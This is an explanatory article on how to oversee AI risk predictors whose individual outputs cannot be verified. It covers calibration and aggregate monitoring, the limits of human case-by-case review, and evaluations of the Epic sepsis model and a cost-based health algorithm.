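# Overseeing AI systems whose individual outputs no human can meaningfully evaluate

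## Why can a single risk score or forecast not be checked?

Many AI systems output a probability, risk score or forecast of something nobody yet knows, such as whether a hospital patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a borrower will repay a loan, or it will rain tomorrow. Computer scientists call such a system a predictor. What later happens in a case is the outcome. Hospitals, lenders and courts act on these numbers, so somebody has to notice when a predictor goes wrong.

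Overseers usually check a worker or a machine by sampling its outputs and judging whether each one is right. This does not work for a predictor, however skilled the overseer is. The alternative is aggregate monitoring, in which the overseer judges the predictor by statistics over many cases.

### One patient and a hundred

Suppose a predictor gives a patient an 80% chance of having a certain disease, and the patient turns out to be well. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that nobody can tell from this one patient whether the predictor malfunctioned, because an 80% chance of disease is also a 20% chance of its absence. If the patient had been ill, that would not have settled the question either, because illness is about as consistent with a prediction of 60% or 95% as with one of 80%.

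Babic and colleagues then suppose instead that the predictor gives 80% to each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease. If 80% were right, about 80 would be ill, give or take about four, and chance could not plausibly explain a count of 30. The predictor is clearly broken, but nobody could identify any single output as the mistake. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of device problems one event at a time, so it has no obvious way to record this kind of failure.

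If a predictor gives an event a 1% chance and the event happens, that is only weak evidence against the predictor. Of 10,000 patients correctly given a 1% risk, about 100 will have the event, and each of those predictions will look like a blunder to someone who sees only that case. Strictly, one outcome can refute only a prediction of 0% or 100%. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) discusses the intuition that 60% was a better prediction than 40% if the event occurred. Scoring rules can quantify that intuition, but statisticians devised them to compare forecasters over repeated predictions, and Höltgen denies that comparing single predictions can validate the method behind them.

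The same holds for forecasts of world events. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) quotes President Obama on the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden: "this was still a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there, but we cannot tell from that alone whether 55% was a better estimate than 90%, or whether 45% would have been a bad one.

Many individual AI outputs can be checked. A second radiologist can read a scan again, and a programmer can run a piece of code. Many of the device reports that Babic and colleagues studied concern checkable faults, such as microbes that a laboratory system misidentified and wrong blood glucose readings. In one case, a patient's negative result from a heart analysis later proved false, and the manufacturer traced the error to an analyst. Each of these outputs was a claim about a sample or a patient that could be shown to be false by examining the sample or patient again.

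A probability such as 30% allows for either outcome, so the result of a single case cannot show whether it was right. This is true even when the outcome is fixed before the probability is computed. An ovarian tumour, for example, is already benign or malignant when it is scored, and surgery will usually show which. The surgeon then knows what the tumour is, but not whether 30% was the right probability to give beforehand. Using software to turn the score into an alert doesn't solve the problem. An alert set to go off at 20% means only that the score has passed 20%, and if the patient stays well, that doesn't show that the alert should not have gone off.

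### One person, many groups

The natural assumption is that each patient has a risk of their own, and that a prediction of 80% is true of a patient if it matches that risk. Dawid looks for such a risk in two ways.

The group-to-individual reading bases a person's risk on frequencies in a group. To estimate the risk that Sam will die in the next 12 months, an insurer can find people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and use their death rate. But the rate changes with the list of characteristics, and nothing in the data identifies the correct list. Matching on everything doesn't solve the problem, because the group shrinks until it holds only Sam, and the death rate in a group of one is either 0% or 100%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

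More data does not settle which group of cases a person's risk should be based on. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his failure rate across all his other exams, or from the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are sensible, but they will typically differ, and neither uses everything we know. In a real case, the actress Angelina Jolie reported in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure, with some caution, to a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure was for a group, but Höltgen thinks Jolie was entitled to call it her own risk, provided one adds that somebody constructed it by a particular method and that another method could have given another number.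 This disagreement makes little difference to an overseer, because Höltgen and Dawid both test predictions on sets of cases.

A patient's estimated risk can depend heavily on how the model was built, even when models rank patients well overall. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the modelling technique, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital behind the training data, and applied each model to the same 100 patients. Models trained on 10,000 synthetic patient records, modelled on real ones, had an average AUC of 0.93 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet the middle 95% of these models' estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and almost the whole scale for one patient. At a decision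 threshold of 10%, which is common for these tumours, an average of 11% of the models gave a different decision from the majority.

Larger samples reduce only part of this variation. When only the random draw of training patients varied, the average spread fell from 22 points with 400 patients to 4 points with 10,000. When all the other choices varied too, it fell only from 46 to 39. Barreñada and colleagues state that "truly individual risks do not exist", but they do not conclude that doctors should stop using the models. A model can improve decisions across a population without giving a trustworthy figure for any one member of it. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* illustrates the same pattern in deep vein thrombosis, where models with similar overall performance gave highly varying predictions for individuals.

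Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, argue that some critics of risk scores misapplied a formula for sample proportions when they used it to calculate a margin of error for one person. Experts bring these scores to court to estimate whether an offender will be violent again. For one band of offenders, the critics gave a range of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual in it, and concluded that the scores were virtually meaningless for individuals. The critics' own example shows the error. In a card game that the player wins on every suit but diamonds, the chance of winning each deal is known to be 75%, yet the critics computed a range of 12% to 99% for a single deal. That range describes neither the known chance nor the outcome of the deal, which is either a win or a loss.

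Dawid's other direction, individual-to-group, starts from the single numbers and works out what should hold for groups if those numbers are right. The first requirement is calibration, which means that about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain should turn out wet. A forecaster can fail this test, but it is easy to pass. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives 50% passes, and so does one who gives only 0% or 100% and is always right. Telling them apart requires checking calibration on subsets of days. If wet and dry days alternate so that every odd day is wet, the 50% forecaster fails on the odd days. The strictest version of the test allows any subset that a checker can pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain.

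Dawid proved that two forecasters who work from the same information and both pass every such test must give nearly the same numbers in the long run. But this result holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, so the tests never determine the number for Sam. A forecaster with more information, such as wind and temperature, would also arrive at different numbers that are equally valid relative to that information. Dawid writes in a footnote that objective individual risks do not exist.

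### What outcomes leave open

Even if each person has a true probability of an outcome, nobody who sees only outcomes can tell whether those probabilities are all 0 or 1 or lie somewhere between. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes this point in a model that supposes Nature assigns each person a probability and then draws the outcome from it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates it with two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The two worlds' weather records look exactly alike.

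So Dwork and colleagues ask for something weaker that an auditor can test. Draw a person at random and attach what really happened to that person. Call this a real pair. Now draw a person in the same way and attach the result of tossing a coin weighted to the predictor's number for them, which gives a simulated pair. A test A is any procedure that looks at a pair and either accepts or rejects it. A predictor is *outcome indistinguishable*, for a given collection of tests and a small tolerance ε, if every test A in the collection satisfies

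|Pr[A accepts a real pair] − Pr[A accepts a simulated pair]| ≤ ε.

In the example of the hundred patients above, the predictor fails the test "accept if the person is ill". The test accepts 30% of the real pairs and 80% of the simulated ones, a gap of 0.5.

The strength of the standard depends on what the auditor can see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival. At the first level, the board sees only patients and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each patient. At the third, it can query the predictor about patients of its own choosing, and at the fourth, it can read the code. The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. Query access makes stronger tests possible for the same computing effort, so Dwork and colleagues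 argue that auditors of risk scores should at least be able to query the predictor, not just receive a file of its past predictions.

A pass means only that no test in the chosen collection found a difference, so an auditor who reports a pass should say which tests were in the collection. Dwork and colleagues say explicitly that a predictor can satisfy the standard and still be far from Nature's probabilities.

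Roth and colleagues point out that anyone can still contest an individual probability that nobody can verify. Suppose two models disagree substantially about many people. Then one can find a large group for which one model's predictions are well above the other's, so their averages for the group differ too. The actual event rate in the group can be measured, and it cannot match both averages, so at least one model is wrong. Shifting that model's predictions for the group to match the observed rate makes it more accurate. Repeating this soon produces two models that nearly agree about nearly everyone, though they may still disagree about 1% of people.

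This is consistent with the result from the 59,400 tumour models because the two rest on different conditions. Roth and colleagues assume that both parties accept the same data, and they let the repaired model take any form. The tumour models were trained on data from three hospitals that used different definitions, and nobody reconciled the models. A clinic also usually sees only one model and has no competing model to compare it with.

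### Ten cases, two predictors

Calibration is one measure for testing predictions over many cases. Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Forecasters usually want this to hold separately within each group of cases that received the same probability. Either way, calibration concerns how many events occur, not which cases have them.

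*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines discrimination as the extent to which cases with the event get higher probabilities than cases without it. The AUC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Once somebody sets a threshold above which the system flags a case, the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that turn out to have the event. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. It improves with calibration and with sharpness, meaning predictions that carry more information than the overall event rate.

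In the invented example below, predictor B always gives half of what predictor A gives.

| Case | Predictor A | Predictor B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | no event |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | no event |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | no event |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | event |
| 5 | 35% | 17.5% | no event |
| 6 | 40% | 20% | no event |
| 7 | 50% | 25% | event |
| 8 | 60% | 30% | no event |
| 9 | 70% | 35% | event |
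| 10 | 80% | 40% | event |
| **Events expected** | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4 observed |
| **AUC** | 0.83 | 0.83 | |
| **Brier score** | 0.157 | 0.224 | |

Four cases with the event and six without make 24 pairs. The case with the event has the higher score in 20 of them, so A's AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. B has the same AUC because halving every probability doesn't change their order. But the two differ in calibration. A's first five probabilities add up to 1 and its last five to 3, which matches the number of events in each half. B's probabilities add up to only 2, although four events occur. At a threshold of 50%, A flags four cases, three of which have the event, so its PPV is 75%. B flags none. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with a real ovarian cancer model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but doctors following the model would then advise even a woman at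 extremely high risk against the more extensive operation.

Calibration alone is not enough either. A predictor that gave 40% to all ten cases would predict the right total but have an AUC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24, worse than B's.

Suppose a reviewer goes through the table row by row and counts which predictor came closer. B comes closer in six of the ten rows, because nothing happens in most rows, and when nothing happens the lower number is closer. The reviewer would therefore prefer B, even though it misses half the events.

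Ten cases are also too few to show that B is wrong. If B's probabilities were correct, four or more events would still occur about one time in nine. The check quickly becomes more reliable with more cases. For a predictor that is off by 20 percentage points on average over a whole population, Höltgen shows that at most about 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases would make it look off by less than 5 percentage points. This assumes that the 500 cases resemble the population the overseer cares about.

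### Late outcomes and crowded inputs

An overseer also has to wait for outcomes. The outcome of a rain forecast is known the next day, but QRISK3 estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes QRISK3 as widely used in British primary care. A doctor who uses QRISK3 to decide on a statin prescription today will not have the full outcome for a decade, and by then the clinic may well be using a different model on different patients.

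The other obstacle is the number of inputs. One violence score that Imrey and Dawid discuss sorts offenders into nine categories, and anyone can look up how many people in a category went on to reoffend. Dwork and colleagues point out that newer predictors may draw on a patient's genome-wide risk factors or a borrower's online transactions and browsing history. With so many measurements, every person's record is unique, so there is no group of people with the same record whose outcomes a reviewer could look up. A reviewer checking the score would have to weigh thousands of measurements unaided or rely on the few that a person can keep in mind.

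## Can a person reviewing one score at a time catch its errors?

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of bad predictions by requiring a person to review the score before making a decision. A judge reads a defendant's risk score before deciding on release, for example, or a loan officer reads an applicant's credit score, and the law expects that person to overrule the score when it is wrong. This safeguard works only if reviewers can tell which scores are wrong.

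### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess credit or screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The supplier must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

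Article 14 requires a person to check each output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with some exceptions for policing and border control). The power to reverse a score is useful only to someone who can recognise a bad one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) calls it a remaining challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

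These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment among the stand-alone uses. Systems already in use by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

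### Forty-one policies and the evidence behind them

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world that call for human judgement when an algorithm makes a prediction. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's privacy law does. Fourteen stress that the human decision-maker keeps discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that the overseer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

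Green concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot reliably perform this kind of oversight. Organizations can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody sign off on each one. Letting reviewers override a system does not guarantee that they will correct it well. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions made the opposite mistake and frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

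Green drew partly on experiments conducted with Yiling Chen, in which people made predictions with the help of a risk score. The score could make their predictions more accurate, but they judged its quality poorly and were typically wrong when they departed from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used the score, and explanations of it did not help. In later experiments by Green and Chen and by others, seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations in simulated court decisions, often without noticing. Asking people for their own prediction before showing them the algorithm's did help.

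Green's review does not pool these results into one estimate, and some of the experiments used laypeople instead of judges. But the review gives a reason to expect the same pattern more widely. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. The staff also get little feedback. Researchers can see that overrides do harm on average by comparing many of them with outcomes, but a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that defendant would have done if released.

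### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the answer at the time, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Aversion is a particular danger with probabilities, because a correct low risk estimate looks like a mistake whenever the event happens. A doctor who trusts the predictor a little less after each such case will eventually distrust it even if nothing is wrong with it.

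Reviewers can over-rely on an AI system even when they are able to check its output. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reviewed the evidence on human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The review describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system suggesting a category for each. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, whatever their experience, even though they had the image in front of them.

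The EDPS also reports a 2025 experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw an AI recommendation and others did not, and only one of the two versions of the AI was designed to reduce bias. The professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they did not tend to follow the fair version more than the unfair one. Part of the reason may be that discrimination shows up in the pattern across many applicants, so a single recommendation gives little sign of which version produced it.

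A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a system is hard to interpret. In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have examined each case and agreed, or they may have stopped examining the cases.

### The Allegheny hotline

The best evidence that reviewers can catch wrong scores comes from a fault in a deployed system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to "screen in", or send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates each child's chance of removal from the home, and another estimates the chance of another call to the hotline. The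 worker sees the highest score either model gives any child on the call. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

It later emerged that database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had scored some families as if parts of their history did not exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most of the scores the workers had seen were right or nearly right. The researchers excluded calls without a score and calls where the worker had no choice, such as those alleging sexual abuse, which left 11,802 calls.

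The workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but they chose different calls. Of the calls that should have been labeled mandatory, according to the recalculated scores, they screened in 58% before the tool and 71% after.

The workers did not follow the scores blindly. They sent 66% of all calls with the mandatory label for investigation, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger where the fault had made scores too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the workers sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

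The investigators' later findings support the workers' judgement. Among screened-in calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others.

This result has three limits. In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from the one the same model gives with corrected inputs. If the model underrated some kind of family, both scores would share the error and the displayed one would count as right. The workers were also much worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones, and they still sent for investigation more than half of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory. Finally, the fault was not random. It hid parts of families' histories, so the families with scores that were too low may have differed from the rest in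 ways that were obvious to anyone who opened the file.

The workers had information that the model lacked. They had heard the call, whereas the score came from administrative data alone. They could also look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct entries while the tool was reading zeros. And they had learned to make these decisions from the raw records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not separate the effects in a study of past decisions, and they ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. One reason to doubt it is the warning by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that people who rely on AI get less practice and can lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

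The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but add that they might then have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

### Twelve per cent or eighteen

The Allegheny workers caught errors when they had something to compare the score with. A low score for a family with a long history of investigations looks wrong to anyone who has read the file. A nurse may notice that a sepsis score is based on another patient's blood test, or may know that the patient has just become confused, which nobody has entered in the record. A reviewer can catch gross faults and missing context like these because a particular fact contradicts the score or never reached the model.

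Suppose a predictor gives a certain kind of patient a 12% risk of sepsis, but 18% of such patients develop it. All the inputs are correct, and nothing at the bedside contradicts the score. To notice the error, a doctor would need an independent estimate accurate to within a few percentage points.

Experience would not help much. A doctor who sees 50 of these patients should expect six cases of sepsis if 12% is right and nine if 18% is right. But even if 12% is right, nine or more cases will occur about one time in seven, and few doctors keep count. The error can still do harm, because if the hospital's software sends an alert at 15%, none of these patients will trigger one.

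Explaining the score does not solve this problem. An explanation may show the doctor that the patient's age and temperature produced the 12%, but not how often such patients develop sepsis. It may even make a wrong output more persuasive. The EDPS cites an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

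### Dividing the work

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an operator who cannot check a computer's decisions in real time can judge only at some "meta level" whether they are acceptable. Several proposals therefore give part of the oversight to people who do not handle individual cases.

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The agency would test this oversight first on laypeople and then on practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm. After that, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it, for example by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities.

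The EDPS focuses on the person who can step in before an output takes effect, but it adds other checks. External auditors would examine how heavily operators depend on the system. Where there are too many decisions to review them all, people would review a representative sample and scrutinize high-risk cases more closely. The EDPS warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and may miss errors in the unsampled cases. A sample of risk scores also helps only if someone collects the outcomes and counts them.

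Another suggestion is to test overseers with planted cases, much as security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. A hospital could plant a record with a corrupted blood test and see whether anyone noticed, but it couldn't test whether reviewers notice a risk score of 12% that should be 18%, because no patient's correct risk is known that precisely.

Gaube and colleagues divide the roles explicitly. Their framework, which grew out of a research seminar in 2025, has at least three layers of oversight:

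- **Real-time overseers** correct or stop single outputs. A radiologist, for example, changes an AI-written report on one patient's brain scan.
- **Systemic overseers** look at results across many cases and can retrain the system or change how people use it. A clinical safety officer might review a run of false alarms, after which the hospital limits the system to certain patients.
- **Compliance overseers** enforce laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to order retraining.

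Overseers at different layers also share information, so a radiologist who keeps seeing the same odd mistake can report it to the developers. In Allegheny, a systemic overseer who compared the tool's inputs with the county's records could have found the false zeros that workers were correcting for one call at a time. Article 14 allows this arrangement because it doesn't require the same person to reverse single outputs and monitor the system for unexpected performance.

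The framework also helps explain why the 12% error belongs to the systemic layer. The first condition Gaube and colleagues list for monitoring is that the overseer has the relevant information. For this error, that information is the sepsis rate among many similar patients, which no doctor can see at one bedside.

The framework has had little testing so far. Gaube and colleagues applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. They did not measure whether dividing the work reduces harm or settle which signals each kind of overseer should receive.

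## What should be measured across a population?

Before an overseer can judge a predictor over many cases, someone has to decide what counts as a case, which event to count and whose results to pool. These choices can change the verdict even when the predictor and the patients stay the same. For example, Epic Systems builds the Epic Sepsis Model into its hospital record software, and several research teams have evaluated the model in different ways.

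### One model, three results

The model's second version gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Higher scores mean a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Each health system chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the model's scores from 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, many of them short emergency visits. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not change what the staff did. Patients developed sepsis in 1,049 of the stays (3.3%).

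The researchers first used the common method of taking one score per stay. They took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86.

They then evaluated the same model hour by hour. Starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62. Because many hospitals mute alerts for a while after one goes off, they also calculated the average with eight hours of muting. It fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

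The proportion of false alarms also differs between stays and individual predictions. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, 14.5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, or about six false alarms for every true one. When each prediction was counted separately, the positive predictive value was 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

The per-stay method makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a patient scores 40 on Tuesday, stays free of sepsis that day and the next, and develops it on Thursday evening after scoring 30 that afternoon. The method keeps only the 30 and counts the stay as a success. It ignores Tuesday's false alarm, although a nurse had to respond to it. The evaluator can discard that alarm only because they know when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knew on Tuesday.

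Length of stay adds to the problem. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay with sepsis was 6.8 days. A patient who leaves after 4.7 hours has received about 19 scores, but a full eight-hour window before sepsis contains 32, so there are more chances of a high score. The method has the opposite effect for patients who stay for days without sepsis, because any high score during those days counts against the model. Tuttle and colleagues judge that the method still inflates the AUC overall. They add that the result doesn't correspond to any coherent clinical decision, because it combines detection over eight hours with false alarms over a whole stay.

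Muting does further damage because many patients who develop sepsis set off false alerts earlier. If a false alert goes off at noon and the patient becomes septic at seven in the evening, an eight-hour mute blocks every alert in between.

The hourly figure is not simply the true one, because it depends on the chosen time windows. It also reflects a harder task, since it compares patients who have been in hospital equally long, after many of the healthier ones have gone home. The right unit depends on how people use the score. The overseer should count alerts if nurses respond to each one, but counting stays makes more sense if the hospital uses the score to put a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay.

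### Four health systems, one average

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 stays in four US health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025.

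| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC per prediction (next 12 hours) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUC is lower per prediction than per stay at all four, but only by 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.24 at the Boston-area hospitals. One likely reason is that those hospitals ran Epic's general version without local tuning, which Tuttle and colleagues expect would have improved it. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate hourly results, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

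Changing the length of the forecast can also improve one measure while worsening another. At Emory, extending it from the next four hours to the rest of the stay worsened the AUC from 0.86 to 0.76, but improved the number of alerts that staff would have to check to find one true case from 24 to 7.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between sites. The model seems better at finding infections that patients bring with them than those that develop in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Another possible reason is that Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

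The published figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases.

A single national performance figure can hide a serious failure in one hospital system, and it can fall when the model's performance hasn't changed anywhere. The average AUC of the four systems, weighted by stays, is 0.89. If Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.72, which would be a serious failure there, the average would slip only to 0.88. If MetroHealth stopped sending data, the average would drop to 0.86, although the model would be working as before in every hospital. A single national threshold would be no better,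 because a score of 35 catches 60% of the cases at MetroHealth, but catching the same share at Michigan requires a threshold of 14.

A pooled figure can still help a buyer compare two products tested on the same patients. But to notice a failure, an overseer needs to compare each hospital with its own past. Even then, the PPV can change because sepsis has become more or less common. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal to divide the PPV by the event rate. In the table, Oregon has the highest PPV, but its flagged patients are only about four times as likely to have sepsis as its average patient, compared with eleven times at MetroHealth.

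### What counts as sepsis

The first version of the model, released in 2018, had a poor record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier evaluations. One, from 2021, found an AUC of 0.63, and the model caught a third of sepsis cases at the threshold tested. Another found an AUC of 0.62, which fell to 0.47, worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent skill may have come from doctors already suspecting sepsis. But a third evaluation, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83.

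These evaluations differed in their hospitals, their definitions of sepsis and the scores they counted, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed. Wong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running both versions on the same patients. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site.

Dutta and colleagues kept the model and the patients fixed and changed only the definition of sepsis. They ran a locally trained second version of the model silently on 198,494 stays in nine hospitals of one health system in the northeastern US, and compared its scores with three standard definitions. Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. SEP-1, the basis of US hospital quality reports, gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for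 tracking sepsis nationally, gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85.

SEP-1 had the best AUC, but Sepsis-3 had the highest PPV at every threshold, partly because it labels more than twice as many patients septic. The AUC for Sepsis-3 also depended on the cut-off time. Dutta and colleagues found that it did not fall when they kept only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis.

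Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, also depends on doctors' actions, because a patient counts as infected only if somebody orders a culture and antibiotics. If the model correctly flags a septic patient whom no doctor ever treats for infection, the studies count the alert as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as infected.

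### Cost in place of illness

An outcome that is easy to record can be a poor substitute for the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. The algorithm is meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicts how much each patient's care will cost over the next year. It uses insurance claims and leaves out race.

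The researchers compared its scores with later costs and illnesses for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large hospital. The scores predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar control and kidney function.

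Both results can be true because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination in medical care. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are. In a simulation that corrected for this underestimate, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

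Comparing the algorithm's predictions with costs would have revealed nothing wrong, however many patients were included. The Society of Actuaries made this mistake when it measured the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

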